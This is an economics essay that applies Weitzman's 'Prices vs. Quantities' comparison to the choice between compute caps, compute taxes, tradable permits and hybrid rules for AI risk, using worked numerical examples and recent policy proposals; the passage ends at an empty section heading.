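# Weitzman's "Prices vs. Quantities" and the choice between caps, taxes and liability for AI risk

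## When does a tax beat a cap?

A government that wants less of a harmful activity can put a price on each unit of it, usually with a tax, or limit the number of units, usually with a cap. Economists have long argued about which works better for pollution. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) gives a rule for choosing when the regulator is unsure of firms' costs, and comparisons of the two instruments still usually start from it. Governments face the same choice with advanced AI, where the activity is the use of compute, the computing work that trains and runs AI systems, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). They could tax compute or cap it. They could also make developers pay for damage afterwards through liability law, which acts as another kind of price.

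The reason for a government to step in is an externality, a harm that an activity does to people who have no part in deciding on it. A firm that trains a risky model weighs the extra revenue against its own bills for chips and electricity. It leaves out possible damage to strangers, so it uses more compute than would be best for everyone together. In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou proposed a corrective (or "Pigouvian") tax, a charge per unit equal to the harm that one more unit does to others. A firm that pays the tax has a reason to take that harm into account, as the legal scholar Shi-Ling Hsu explains in *Prices versus quantities*. In 1968 John Dales suggested a cap instead, where the government fixes a total and issues permits for it that firms may trade.

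### Tax and cap when everything is known

The best amount of compute depends on two curves. Marginal value is what one more unit is worth to its user. It falls as compute grows because users run their most valuable jobs first. Marginal harm is the expected damage one more unit does to others. Another unit is worth adding as long as its value exceeds its harm, so the best amount is where the curves cross.

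In an invented example, firms use x units of compute, with a marginal value of 60 − 2x and a marginal harm of x. The two are equal at x = 20, where each is 20. Without a rule, firms keep adding compute until another unit is worth nothing to them, at x = 30. With a tax of 20 per unit, they stop at x = 20, where marginal value has fallen to 20. A cap of 20 units gives the same amount, and its permits trade at a price of 20.

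Under certainty, a tax and a cap work equally well. Weitzman pointed out that naming the right price is also no easier than naming the right quantity, because both require exactly the same information. He thought the average Western economist had at least a vague preference for prices, but he found little in economic theory to support it as a general rule. In his model, one instrument can have an advantage over the other only because of something the regulator does not know.

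### What changes when the regulator is unsure

The regulator commits to a tax or a cap before firms find out what compute is worth to them. Weitzman attributed the regulator's error mostly to an information gap and less to genuine randomness. Even the engineers closest to production cannot tell in advance which method will be cheapest, and a central office knows less than they do.

Weitzman assumes that the regulator sets a single tax or cap and keeps it until the next revision. In principle the regulator could publish a schedule with a different tax or cap for every possible state of the world, but Weitzman ruled this out as impractical, because such a schedule is expensive to draw up and often only the firm knows which state has occurred. Rules somewhat richer than a single number can do better, but they are more complex. If regulators could revise continually and firms responded at once,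 the choice of instrument would not matter.

Weitzman (2018) later restated the difference between the two instruments in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, where he described a fixed price as stabilizing marginal cost while the quantity varies, and a fixed quantity as doing the reverse. Hsu gives an example from the financial crisis, when carbon emissions in the United States fell by 6.6 percent as the economy shrank. In a permit market that covered power stations in the northeastern states, the cap stayed the same and the auction price dropped by 30 percent between June and September 2009. Under a carbon tax, the price would have stayed the same and the entire adjustment would have been in emissions.

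### Deriving the formula

The marginal value and marginal harm curves are both straight lines. As compute grows, marginal value falls at rate v and marginal harm rises at rate d. The regulator's error about marginal value is θ, which is zero on average and has variance σ², the average of θ².

The best cap limits compute to the level where expected marginal value equals marginal harm. The best tax rate equals the marginal harm at that level, because any other rate would move average compute away from that level without reducing how much compute varies.

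Suppose compute turns out to be worth θ more per unit than the regulator expected. Under the cap, firms use the same amount of compute, but under the tax they expand until its marginal value falls back to the tax rate. If marginal value falls by v with each extra unit, they use θ/v more units.

What are the extra units worth to society? To the users, the first is worth θ more than the tax and the last is worth just the tax, so the value above the tax forms a triangle with area θ²/(2v). Harm also starts at the level of the tax, but it climbs by d with every unit, so the harm above the tax forms a triangle with area dθ²/(2v²). The difference between the triangles is the net gain from letting compute move. The same expression holds when θ is negative and firms cut back. Averaging over the possible errors turns θ² into σ² and gives the expected advantage of the tax over the cap:

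Δ = σ²/(2v) − dσ²/(2v²) = σ²(v − d)/(2v²)

The tax is better when Δ is positive, which happens when marginal value falls more steeply than marginal harm rises (v > d). The cap is better when v < d. The size of the regulator's error doesn't affect which instrument is better, only how much better it is.

In the 1974 paper this is equation (20), and it looks a little different:

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²)

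Weitzman wrote about producing a good, so he would treat clean air, rather than pollution, as the product. For compute, the good is avoided harm, which firms produce by giving up compute. Its marginal cost is the value lost, which rises with slope v, so C″ = v. Its marginal benefit falls as the remaining compute becomes less harmful, so B″ = −d. Substituting these into Weitzman's formula gives the one above.

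The economists Pizer and Prest explain the result geometrically. An ideal policy would charge firms along the marginal harm curve. A tax is a horizontal line and a cap is a vertical one, so a tax is the closer approximation when the curve is flat, and a cap is closer when the curve is steep.

### The example with an error in it

Let marginal value now be 60 − 2x + θ, where θ is +4 or −4 with equal probability. Then v = 2 and σ² = 16. The best cap and the best tax are both still 20. Under the tax, compute is 22 when value is high and 18 when it is low.

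If marginal harm equals x, then d = 1. The value triangle averages 4 and the harm triangle averages 2, so the tax does better by 2 on average. If marginal harm is steeper, say 6x − 100 near x = 20, it still equals 20 at x = 20, but d = 6. The value triangle still averages 4, but the harm triangle now averages 12, so the cap does better by 8 on average.

Neither instrument produces the ideal amount, which is what a regulator would pick if they knew θ in advance. With d = 1 and high value, the ideal is 21.33. The cap falls short of it, and the tax overshoots it by a smaller margin.

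| | d = 1 | d = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal compute (high value / low value) | 21.33 / 18.67 | 20.5 / 19.5 |
| Compute under the cap | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 |
| Compute under the tax | 22 / 18 | 22 / 18 |
| Expected loss under the cap | 2.67 | 1 |
| Expected loss under the tax | 0.67 | 9 |
| Advantage of the tax, Δ | +2 | −8 |

The tax's loss is always (d/v)² times the cap's, which here means a quarter of it with d = 1 and nine times it with d = 6. The difference between the two policies looks modest compared with the loss from having no rule. Without one, society would be worse off than under the tax by about 150 with d = 1 and by 400 with d = 6. Those figures depend on invented curves, but Δ only compares the two policies with each other, and both may be far better than none.

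### Why doubt about the harm drops out

The formula includes the regulator's uncertainty about value but not about harm, which is surprising when the size of the hazard is the main thing in dispute.

Firms respond to what compute is worth to them, not to harm that falls on others, so news about harm doesn't change how much compute they use under either a tax or a cap. Suppose marginal harm is equally likely to be 10 higher or 10 lower than expected, whatever the value of θ. With d = 1, this raises the expected loss by 16.67 under both instruments, so the expected loss is still 2 lower under the tax. Learning more about the harm would be very valuable to a regulator, but this kind of uncertainty gives no reason to prefer one instrument over the other.

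The argument holds only if the two errors are independent. If compute tends to be most valuable when it is most dangerous, the formula gains another term. The harm must also be the average harm at each level of compute. A change in the estimate of d itself changes the comparison.

### When prices go badly wrong

A tax is risky when marginal value is nearly flat. Many uses of compute are then worth about the same, so nearly all of them go ahead if the tax is slightly too low, and nearly all stop if it is slightly too high. In the table, only v varies, while d = 1, σ² = 16, and the best cap and tax are both 20.

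| v | Compute under the tax moves by | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | ±0.5 | +0.9 |
| 2 | ±2 | +2 |
| 1 | ±4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | ±8 | −16 |
| 0.2 | ±20 | −160 |

At the steep end, it hardly matters which instrument the regulator uses, because compute barely moves. At the flat end, the tax's disadvantage grows without limit. The tax's advantage is limited, because maximizing Δ over v for a given d yields σ²/(8d). That maximum is 2 here, and the example with v = 2 and d = 1 already reaches it.

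Weitzman noticed this lopsidedness, writing that prices can be "a disastrous choice of instrument far more often than quantities can". Either a very steep benefit curve or a very flat cost curve is enough to make the tax's losses enormous. Its gains are enormous only if both curves are almost flat and the cost curve is still the steeper one. In a footnote he imagined an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines and the military to supply the planes is wasteful, because some could fly more cheaply than others, but he would still do it, since a price would leave the number of flights uncertain. Too few would mean disaster, and any extra would be useless. He expected similar kinks in the benefit curve elsewhere, for instance at the level of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming.

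Another of Weitzman's footnotes adds to the case for caution by considering a regulator who is also unsure how strongly firms respond to a tax. In the example, one unit of tax moves compute by 0.5. If the true figure is 0.25 or 0.75 with equal chances, independent of θ, the tax's advantage with d = 1 shrinks from 2 to 1.5, and the cap's advantage with d = 6 grows from 8 to 11. The tax does worse because an unexpectedly large response adds more damage than an unexpectedly small one avoids.

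Paulson-Gjerde and Grossman (2015) give this view some support in *Implications of nonlinearity in environmental instrument choice*. They replaced the straight lines with curves and multiplied costs by the error, where Weitzman had added it. Expected welfare then depended on the error's whole distribution under a price, but not on its variance under a quantity rule. They thought a large variance might even turn the gain from a price into a net loss. Their comparison ends in an inequality without numbers, so it supports the direction of Weitzman's remark but doesn't show how often the bad cases occur.

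The formula, however, lets compute change by the full θ/v, even if that takes it below zero. *The Weitzman price corner* (Goodkind and Coggins, 2015) allows for industries that respond to a tax by cutting pollution completely or not at all. It finds that when cost uncertainty is high, these corner outcomes give the tax an extra advantage, which can be enough to reverse a recommendation for a cap. The running example shows part of the reason. With v = 0.1 and d = 1, the formula puts the tax 720 behind the cap. But compute cannot fall from 20 to −20, and once it stops at zero, the tax is only 430 behind, before any adjustment of the rate. The cap still wins by a wide margin, but the formula is least reliable where it gives the most extreme values of Δ. The claim "far more often" is also about combinations of slopes, and how often a real regulator meets them is an empirical question.

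### Small errors and extreme losses

Weitzman derived the formula by assuming that uncertainty about marginal cost is small enough for straight lines to fit the marginal curves near the planned quantity. He called the approximation local and cited a theorem by Paul Samuelson that justifies using only means and variances when risks are small. Malcomson (1978) objected to the approximation in *Prices vs. Quantities: A Critical Note on the Use of Approximations*, and Weitzman (1978) responded in *Reply to "Prices vs. Quantities"*. If the marginal curves are straight, as Weitzman's 2018 paper assumes, the formula is exact for errors of any size, as long as there is no corner solution, such as a quantity of zero. The objection matters when the curves bend within the range over which the quantity can vary under a tax.

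The formula can favour the wrong instrument when losses are extreme. Suppose that, in the example with d = 1, society loses a further 50 if compute goes above 20.5. The slopes at x = 20 are unchanged, so the formula still puts the tax ahead by 2. But a tax of 20 sends compute to 22 half the time, which leaves the tax 23 behind the cap. A regulator who knows this threshold can raise the tax to 23, which keeps compute at 20.5 or below. Average compute then falls to 18.5, and the cap still wins by about 1.4. If θ had no known upper limit, no tax could guarantee that compute would not exceed the threshold, but a cap that firms obey would.

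A large loss does not by itself favor a cap. If every unit of compute did the same 1,000 of harm, d would be zero and the formula would favor a tax, though a very high one. The case for a cap also depends on the regulator having some idea that the cliff is near. If the regulator knows that a cliff exists but thinks it equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100 units, each unit of compute carries the same small chance of setting off the loss of 50. That adds 0.5 to marginal harm throughout the range without changing its slope, so the tax keeps its lead of 2.

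All of this assumes that the regulator can attach probabilities to its errors. Hill (2024), in *Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty*, drops that assumption, with carbon emissions in mind. His regulator considers a set of probability distributions and judges each policy by its expected total cost under the least favorable one. If the set contains a single distribution, this reduces to Weitzman's comparison. If the regulator knows only which cost curves are possible, not their probabilities, the best cap is always at least as good as the best tax. It is strictly better when the regulator has no specific information about the slope of marginal costs, and Hill reads the latest report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as providing none. Between these extremes, the choice depends on how much of the regulator's uncertainty is ordinary risk and how much is ignorance of the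 probabilities.

Much of that result comes from the decision rule. A regulator who looks only at the least favorable distribution counts the tax's bad outcomes in full and gives little credit for the good ones. A regulator willing to average over rough guesses would go back to comparing v with d. Hill would reply that for some hazards the guesses have no scientific basis, and that a policy based on them has the same weakness.

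## Should AI compute be capped or taxed?

The 2026 essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* compares caps and taxes for AI, starting from an idea close to Weitzman's. It favors a cap where harm jumps once compute passes some level, and a tax where harm rises smoothly. A cap would therefore suit catastrophic misuse and misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend), while a tax would suit unemployment and other social harms that grow with use. The author is unsure whether a slowdown will ever be desirable and addresses only how a government should carry one out.

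The proposal targets research and development (R&D) compute, including experiments and failed runs as well as a model's final training run. Final runs use about 10 percent of R&D compute, though that estimate rests mainly on one company in one year. Most algorithmic progress comes from the other 90 percent. Each company would face a hard cap on its yearly R&D compute and a progressive tax on use just below the cap. The tax would start at a level of use high enough to exempt small firms. A separate cap on single training runs would act as a backstop, because a company can disguise scattered experiments as computing for customers more easily than it can disguise one huge run. Companies could earn a higher R&D cap by convincing the regulator that they can manage faster progress safely.

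According to the essay, a cap on each company's compute has some weaknesses. A company could split itself into several entities to multiply its allowance, and the cap restrains only the leaders, so followers catch up.

### Does a catastrophe threshold favor a cap?

The essay's case for a hard cap rests on catastrophe being all-or-nothing. The earlier cliff example showed that such harm favors a cap only if the regulator has some idea where the threshold lies. An example with a larger loss shows how much this knowledge matters. Suppose compute does no harm until it crosses a threshold, and crossing it causes a loss of 400. Marginal value is still 60 − 2x + θ, where θ is +4 or −4.

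If the regulator knows the threshold is 21, a cap of 21 lets firms use every safe unit. A tax must be set at 22 to hold compute to 21 when value is high. When value is low, that rate cuts compute to 17, and society gives up four safe units with no gain in safety. On average the tax yields 36 less than the cap. A lower tax does even worse, because compute then crosses the threshold at least half the time.

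Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 10 to 30. Expected marginal harm is then a constant 20 over that range, because the loss of 400 is spread evenly over 20 units. The best tax rate is 20, the best cap is 20 units, and the tax gives an expected net benefit 4 higher than the cap.

Partial knowledge gives results in between:

| What the regulator knows about the threshold | Slope of expected marginal harm (d) | Advantage of the tax, Δ |
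|---|---|---|
| It lies at 21 | A jump at 21 | −36 |
| It lies between 15 and 25, and the chance per unit rises steadily from zero | 8 | −12 |
| It lies between 10 and 30, and the chance per unit rises steadily from zero | 2 | 0 |
| It lies between 10 and 30, with equal chance everywhere | 0 | +4 |

Even for a sudden catastrophe, then, the choice depends on how steeply expected harm rises near the planned level of compute. The essay stresses that nobody knows where dangerous capabilities begin, which weakens its argument for a cap. The essay also argues that slower growth gives evaluators time to catch a dangerous capability as it emerges, a benefit that a comparison over a single period leaves out.

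If the possible loss is large enough, a cap can again be better than a tax. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the driver should stop, not just slow down. If the loss in the example rises to 1,200 and the threshold is still equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 30, each unit beyond 10 adds 60 of expected harm and is worth at most 44, so the best policy is to stay at 10. The bottom of the range then has the same effect as a known threshold, and a cap of 10 beats the best tax by 40. If the threshold could be at any level of compute, however low, the best amount may be zero, and a prohibitive tax achieves that as well as a ban does.

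### Carbon, and what irreversibility changes

Economists, including Pizer (1997) in *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited*, have applied the same comparison to carbon. The usual argument for a carbon tax is that the harm comes from the stock of carbon dioxide, which builds up over many decades. One year's emissions add little to that stock, so the last ton of the year does about as much damage as the first, and marginal harm is nearly flat. If a tax lets emissions run high one year, the government can raise the tax later to make up the difference.

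AI research also builds up a stock of algorithms and know-how, so part of the argument carries over. But if compute use more than doubles every year, each year's use exceeds that of all earlier years combined. One year's choices can then change the total substantially, so marginal harm may be far from flat. A government also cannot make up later for crossing an irreversible threshold.

Irreversibility makes the loss larger, which calls for a higher tax or a lower cap, and it rules out correcting a mistake afterwards. The chance to learn more before taking an irreversible step is another reason for strictness under either instrument. But irreversibility does not by itself make marginal harm rise more steeply with compute, so it favors a cap over a tax only when a brief overshoot could do the permanent damage.

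Irreversible investment by firms slightly favors the tax. Baldursson and von der Fehr (2004), in *Prices vs. Quantities: The Irrelevance of Irreversibility*, modeled polluters that could cut emissions flexibly or invest in equipment they could never resell. Under tradable quotas, the fluctuating permit price made firms delay that investment. By their formula, at an interest rate of 5 percent, the tax remains better until the marginal harm curve is about 2 percent steeper than the marginal cost curve, a tiny change from Weitzman's rule. They also found that a quota is optimal when damage grows without limit past a known critical level, and that a tax is optimal when damage is proportional to emissions.

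### When compute is most valuable and most dangerous at once

The basic formula assumes that the regulator's errors about value and harm are unrelated. For AI this is doubtful. A breakthrough that lets AI do more research by itself would make compute more valuable and probably more dangerous, and under a tax, firms would respond by using more of it. Weitzman covered this case in a footnote. If cov is the covariance of the two errors (the average of their product), his result becomes:

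Δ = σ²(v − d)/(2v²) − cov/v

If each of the θ/v extra units that firms use under a tax does more harm than expected, the tax allows extra harm that a cap would have prevented. This extra harm averages cov/v over all cases.

With d = 1, the tax's advantage was 2. If marginal harm is 1.5 higher than expected whenever value is 4 higher, and 1.5 lower whenever value is 4 lower, the covariance is 6. The new term then reduces the tax's advantage by 3, so the cap is better by 1. A shift of 1 in marginal harm, which averages 20, would be enough for a tie. If compute tended to be most valuable when it was safest, the tax's advantage would grow instead.

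The slowdown essay raises a related problem about who gets the compute. A tax is attractive partly because it stops less valuable uses while the most valuable ones continue. But the highest bidders may also be the riskiest, such as companies using AI to speed up AI development. A cap with tradable permits has the same problem, because trading also sends compute to the highest bidder. Limits on particular firms or uses would avoid it, as would a tax rate that rose with risk.

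### A few developers with similar technology

So far the example has treated the industry as one firm. With several firms, a tax has an extra advantage over fixed quotas because it lets the firms with the best uses expand while others cut back. Weitzman worked this out for n similar firms whose errors have correlation ρ. In the notation used here, with v as the slope for the whole industry and σ² as the variance of each firm's error, the tax's advantage over fixed quotas is:

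Δₙ = σ²/(2v) − (dσ²/(2v²)) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If all the errors move together, ρ is 1, so the bracket equals 1 and the formula reduces to the original. If they are independent, the bracket shrinks to 1/n. One firm's increase then tends to offset another's decrease, so total compute moves less and the tax causes less harm.

With d = 6, the cap won by 8. With four firms whose errors are independent, the tax would win by 1, but if the errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.9, the quotas still win by 7.1. Weitzman expected ρ to be close to 1 when producers use similar technology, and the few developers at the frontier of AI use similar chips and methods, so this argument for a tax is weak for them. It is stronger for a tax on the many businesses that run AI models for unrelated purposes.

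Permit trading gives a cap much of the flexibility of a tax, because the market moves compute to the firms that value it most. Weitzman noted that with trading, caps and taxes compare as they would for a single producer. In the example with d = 6 and four independent firms, tradable permits beat fixed quotas by 3 and the tax by 2. With a correlation of ρ = 0.9 between firms, trading improves on fixed quotas by only 0.3, because firms that all want more compute at the same time have few permits to sell one another.

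### Two permit proposals

Two 2026 proposals would bring tradable permits to AI for quite different purposes. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* aims to make frontier development safer. A regulator would cap the total compute available for high-stakes training runs in a given period. Independent evaluators would assign each developer a risk multiplier, so a developer with strong safeguards would need fewer permits per unit of compute. Random audits and escalating penalties would enforce the cap, and money from permit auctions could pay for auditing in countries that lack it.

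Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose tradable permits in *AI Cap-and-Trade* to reduce emissions and help small companies compete. They would require permits only for inference, which means running finished models for customers, because they think a blanket cap on development compute would be harsh and damage research. Companies would receive free permits and could sell any they did not need.

Despite its name, this scheme has little in common with the cap in Weitzman's comparison. Allowances would depend on each company's use and an efficiency benchmark, so the total could grow as use grew. Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies use less compute under their system, but in their model companies can buy or sell any number of allowances at a fixed price, so the price alone determines how much compute they use, whatever the number of allowances. The proof therefore describes the effect of a tax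 with a rebate.

Both schemes also depend on how well a permit measures harm. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, but a FLOP of frontier research is not interchangeable with a FLOP used by a startup, as noted in the slowdown essay. If a startup sold its permits to a frontier developer, total compute would stay at the cap while expected harm rose. Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm", and his risk multipliers would narrow the gap between the two if evaluators could measure risk well. If they set a dangerous developer's multiplier too low, trading would shift more compute to that developer.

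### What a higher price does to safety work

Developers also use compute for safety work, and a formula based on total compute ignores how they divide it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which each developer splits its compute between performance and safety. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning but makes its system harder to keep safe.

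A higher compute price for everyone leads developers to cut back on both safety and performance work. In the model, this makes a disaster less likely only if the safety gained from lower performance outweighs the safety lost from doing less safety work. If safety and performance respond equally strongly to extra compute, this condition holds only when a 1 percent gain in performance reduces safety by more than 1 percent. Otherwise, a higher price makes a disaster more likely.

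Jensen and colleagues found that a very large subsidy to a single developer could make the risk as small as the regulator liked, because rivals would be unable to compete and the developer could concentrate on safety. A moderate subsidy could increase the risk by making rivals cut corners to keep up. These results come from solving the model numerically at selected values, not from a general proof, but they are a good reason not to assume that expensive compute means safe AI. The same caution applies to a cap on total compute, which also limits the resources developers can put into safety.

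### Taxes with other aims

Most of the compute and token taxes proposed in 2026 have little to do with catastrophic risk. (A token tax charges for each small piece of text that a language model processes.) Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* divides supporters into those who want to slow AI adoption and those who want to rebuild the tax code for an economy dominated by AI. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists several such American plans. Senator Bernie Sanders proposes a one-time tax, paid in company stock, to start a public wealth fund, and Senator Mark Kelly wants technology firms to pay into a fund for workers and infrastructure. Virginia lawmakers have approved a tax on the electricity that data centers use.

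A tax designed to raise revenue need not equal marginal harm. In the running example without errors, a tax of 30 would raise the most money but hold compute to 15, below the best amount of 20 when d = 1. The newsletter post *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Economic Forces, 2026) objects that compute is an input to everything from drug discovery to weather forecasting, so taxing it makes the whole economy less productive. This objection is strong against a revenue tax but weaker against a corrective tax, which is meant to discourage harmful use. Against a corrective tax, the post argues that compute may also benefit outsiders, in which case the right policy could be a subsidy. It also objects that lawmakers would struggle to define taxable compute and that data centers could move abroad, problems that apply to both kinds of tax.

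Taxes meant to address AI's effect on jobs are hard to set in advance, because nobody yet knows whether AI will mostly replace workers or make them more productive. In *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, Choi and Connell (2026) extended an economic model of automation and concluded that this uncertainty makes any fixed policy too fragile. The slowdown essay proposes taxing deployment at a rate that rises with a model's capability, but only if evidence shows that more capable models are replacing workers. Companies could avoid such a tax by running freely downloadable models on their own machines, which limits how high the rate could go.

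### How caps and taxes wear off

Better algorithms weaken a cap over time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.5 each year. At that rate, a cap of 20 units would allow as much after one year as 70 units did at the start, and as much as 245 after two. To hold capabilities steady, the regulator would have to cut the cap to 5.7 units after one year and 1.6 after two. Limiting R&D compute, as the slowdown essay suggests, would slow algorithmic progress itself, though research published elsewhere would continue.

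A tax weakens even faster if AI also becomes more useful and firms will pay more for compute. If marginal value rises to 80 − 2x, a tax of 20 lets compute grow from 20 to 30. A cap still holds compute at 20, but the permit price doubles to 40. That price is what a firm gains by secretly using one more unit, so the cap becomes harder to enforce.

The slowdown essay uses the word "overhang" for the growing gap between what developers could build and what the rules allow. Chips and algorithms keep improving during a six-month pause, for example, so progress may speed up sharply when the pause ends. If the pause ends long before dangerous capabilities arrive, it may provide no extra time when time matters most. A tax reduces some of the overhang because firms can pay to expand, but it also slows development less. The essay therefore recommends caps that rise at an adjustable pace and taxes with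 variable rates.

Another approach is to limit time instead of compute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called for slower gains in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for their own AI research. Anthropic has committed to a wait of 14 days.

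A waiting period for new models is a quantity rule, because its length is fixed while its cost depends on how useful the new model is. Better algorithms do not shorten the wait, but developers can keep working with their previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the idea in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Amodei had argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposal would not gain that much time. Their numbers come from a single forecasting model, and the delay is short largely because each new AI model is only slightly better than the previous one. If each were a bigger advance, the same wait would slow research more.

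## Do rules that combine taxes, caps and testing do better?

Weitzman called choosing between a single price and a single quantity a "second best" problem, because a regulator has other options. A rule that covers every state of the world may be too complicated, but a government could still announce two prices or a schedule of prices. Other economists later calculated how much better such rules do. Several have recently added testing and learning, with AI in mind.

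### Permits with two prices, and a tax that follows harm

In *Effluent Charges and Licenses Under Uncertainty* (1976), Marc Roberts and Michael Spence added a price ceiling and a price floor to tradable permits. Firms can emit more than their permits allow by paying a fixed penalty per extra unit, and the government pays them a smaller fixed amount for each unused permit. Permits therefore never trade above the penalty or below the payment. Between those limits the system works like a cap, and at either limit it works like a tax. It becomes a pure tax if the penalty and payment are equal and a pure cap if they are far enough apart, so the best combination does at least as well as either.

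In the running example with d = 1, suppose the government issues 20 permits with a price ceiling of 21.33 and a price floor of 18.67. When value is high, firms pay the penalty and expand to 21.33 units. When it is low, they hand back permits and cut to 18.67 units. Both amounts are ideal, but two prices are enough only because the error θ has two possible values.

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell (2002) went further in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, arguing that Weitzman's case for caps depends on restricting the tax to a single rate. If the rate on each unit equals the harm that unit does, a firm's total bill equals the total harm, and the firm chooses the ideal amount of compute whatever compute turns out to be worth. With d = 1, it would pay 1 for the first unit and 20 for the twentieth. A regulator unsure of the harm can set the rate on each unit to its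 expected harm, and Kaplow and Shavell showed that this schedule still beats a fixed quantity.

The table compares the rules when θ can lie anywhere between about −6.9 and +6.9 with equal chance, which keeps σ² at 16.

| Rule | Expected loss, d = 1 | Expected loss, d = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 20 | 2.67 | 1 |
| Tax of 20 | 0.67 | 9 |
| 20 permits with the best ceiling and floor | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Tax schedule that follows marginal harm | 0 | 0 |

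The best price ceiling and floor are 21.4 and 18.6 when d = 1, and 24.2 and 15.8 when d = 6. When harm rises more steeply, the best gap between them is wider, which makes the system behave more like a cap.

Both rules require the regulator to estimate marginal harm over a range of compute, while a single tax or cap needs only the level where value and harm cross. Roberts and Spence's regulator also needs some idea of how far value might differ from its estimate in order to space the two prices well. The government must be willing to sell extra allowances at the ceiling price, so total compute has no firm limit. When several firms face a harm schedule, each firm's rate depends on their combined compute, which they have to predict. Near a known catastrophe threshold, the rate would jump so high that the schedule would act as a cap. The layered tax and cap in the slowdown essay is a rough version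 of such a schedule.

The perfect score in the last row also depends on compute being no more dangerous when it is more valuable. With the covariance of 6 used earlier, a schedule with slope 1 lets compute vary too much. A slope of 2.8 would restore the perfect score, but the regulator would have to know the covariance to choose it. If law or politics restricts the government to one tax rate, the choice between a tax and a cap again depends on how v compares with d.

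### A developer that learns in private

A harm schedule can be no more accurate than the regulator's estimate of harm, and a developer may learn about the danger long before the regulator does. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, study a regulator who doesn't know what the developer will learn, or how fast. In their model, the technology is either safe or harmful. The developer decides how far to take its research, learns privately along the way, and can stop at any point but cannot undo what it has done. Given the same belief about safety, the developer wants to go at least as far as the regulator does. The regulator can tax research according to the level reached, but cannot make payments depend on whether the technology proves harmful.

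The regulator judges each rule by its worst result across the ways the developer might learn. The best rule charges a fixed entry fee, leaves further research untaxed, and sets a hard quota.

The fee equals what the developer would expect to gain by going all the way to the quota without learning anything. New information can only raise the value of taking part, so the developer always accepts and the regulator is sure of the revenue. With no tax per unit, early stopping remains informative. If a developer is keener to continue than the regulator but still wants to stop, a regulator with the same information would want to stop too. A tax could make the developer stop when the regulator would have continued.

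The quota addresses what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, when the developer is confident enough to continue but the regulator, holding the same belief, would not continue. The regulator would relax the quota for a developer with strong evidence of safety. But no tax schedule can separate strong optimism from weak optimism in the worst case, so the quota applies to both.

An example adapted from theirs, with invented numbers, shows how a proportional tax fails. If the technology is safe, each unit of research is worth 1 to the developer and to society. If it is harmful, the developer loses 1 per unit, while society loses 1 per unit plus a hundredth of the square of the number of units. Both start 60 percent confident that the technology is safe. The developer therefore expects to gain 0.2 per unit before tax, so a tax of 0.5 per unit stops all research.

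Suppose the developer can run a test that a safe technology always passes and a harmful one passes slightly less than half the time. A pass raises its confidence that the technology is safe to just over 75 percent. Its expected gain rises to just over 0.5 per unit, which is enough to cover the tax, so it continues as far as it can. Society's expected net benefit is about 20 at 100 units of research, zero at 200 and −1,600 at 1,000, and the expected loss grows without limit if research does. Raising the tax to 0.9 makes such a loss less likely but doesn't rule it out. The developer would then need a much more reliable test to continue, such as one that a harmful technology passes only 7 percent of the time, and society would expect to lose once research went beyond about 2,000 units. Only a tax of 1 or more rules out such losses, and it does so by ending all research.

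With a quota of 25 and no tax, society's expected gain is 2.5 if the developer learns nothing and 8.75 if it has the test. The test was very harmful under the tax but helps here, because the developer uses the result to stop early and the quota prevents it from going too far.

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's worst case, the developer learns gradually. Bad news could arrive at any level of research, and its absence raises the developer's confidence just enough to make continuing worthwhile. They consider this pattern natural where harms are rare and extreme, as with pandemics or AI catastrophes, since every stretch without a disaster looks like evidence of safety. The pattern is the same under a proportional tax, although the news must be somewhat more informative to keep the developer going. A tax that rises steeply enough protects the regulator, and a hard quota is the extreme case of such a tax.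 The proportional tax's weakness is therefore its constant rate, as it was for Kaplow and Shavell.

A fixed quota could block a safe technology forever. If the regulator also learns, the best quota loosens or tightens as the regulator's own beliefs change, regardless of the developer's assurances. This resembles a "regulatory sandbox", which lets firms try out products within set limits, under supervision.

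The November 2025 revision drops the entry fee. In the 2024 version, the regulator counts revenue as a gain, so in the example it would set a fee of 10 and a quota of 50. At 50 units the technology's expected benefits and harms to society cancel out, so the regulator's only gain is the fee. If the government hands the money back and cares only about the technology's effects, the fee serves no purpose and the quota falls to 25. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove in the revision that, among rules with the best worst-case result, this rule is the only one a regulator would never be tempted to change midway. A developer cannot get a looser quota by pausing, because the regulator would take the pause as a sign that research had already gone far enough.

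The result depends on judging rules by their worst case and on the developer being more eager than the regulator to continue. A regulator who knew how the developer learned could usually do better with a tax tailored to that process, though the right tax would be very sensitive to its details. If the developer were more cautious than the regulator, perhaps because most of the benefits went to other people, it could stop too early, and a quota would not prevent that.

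### Limited tests before approval

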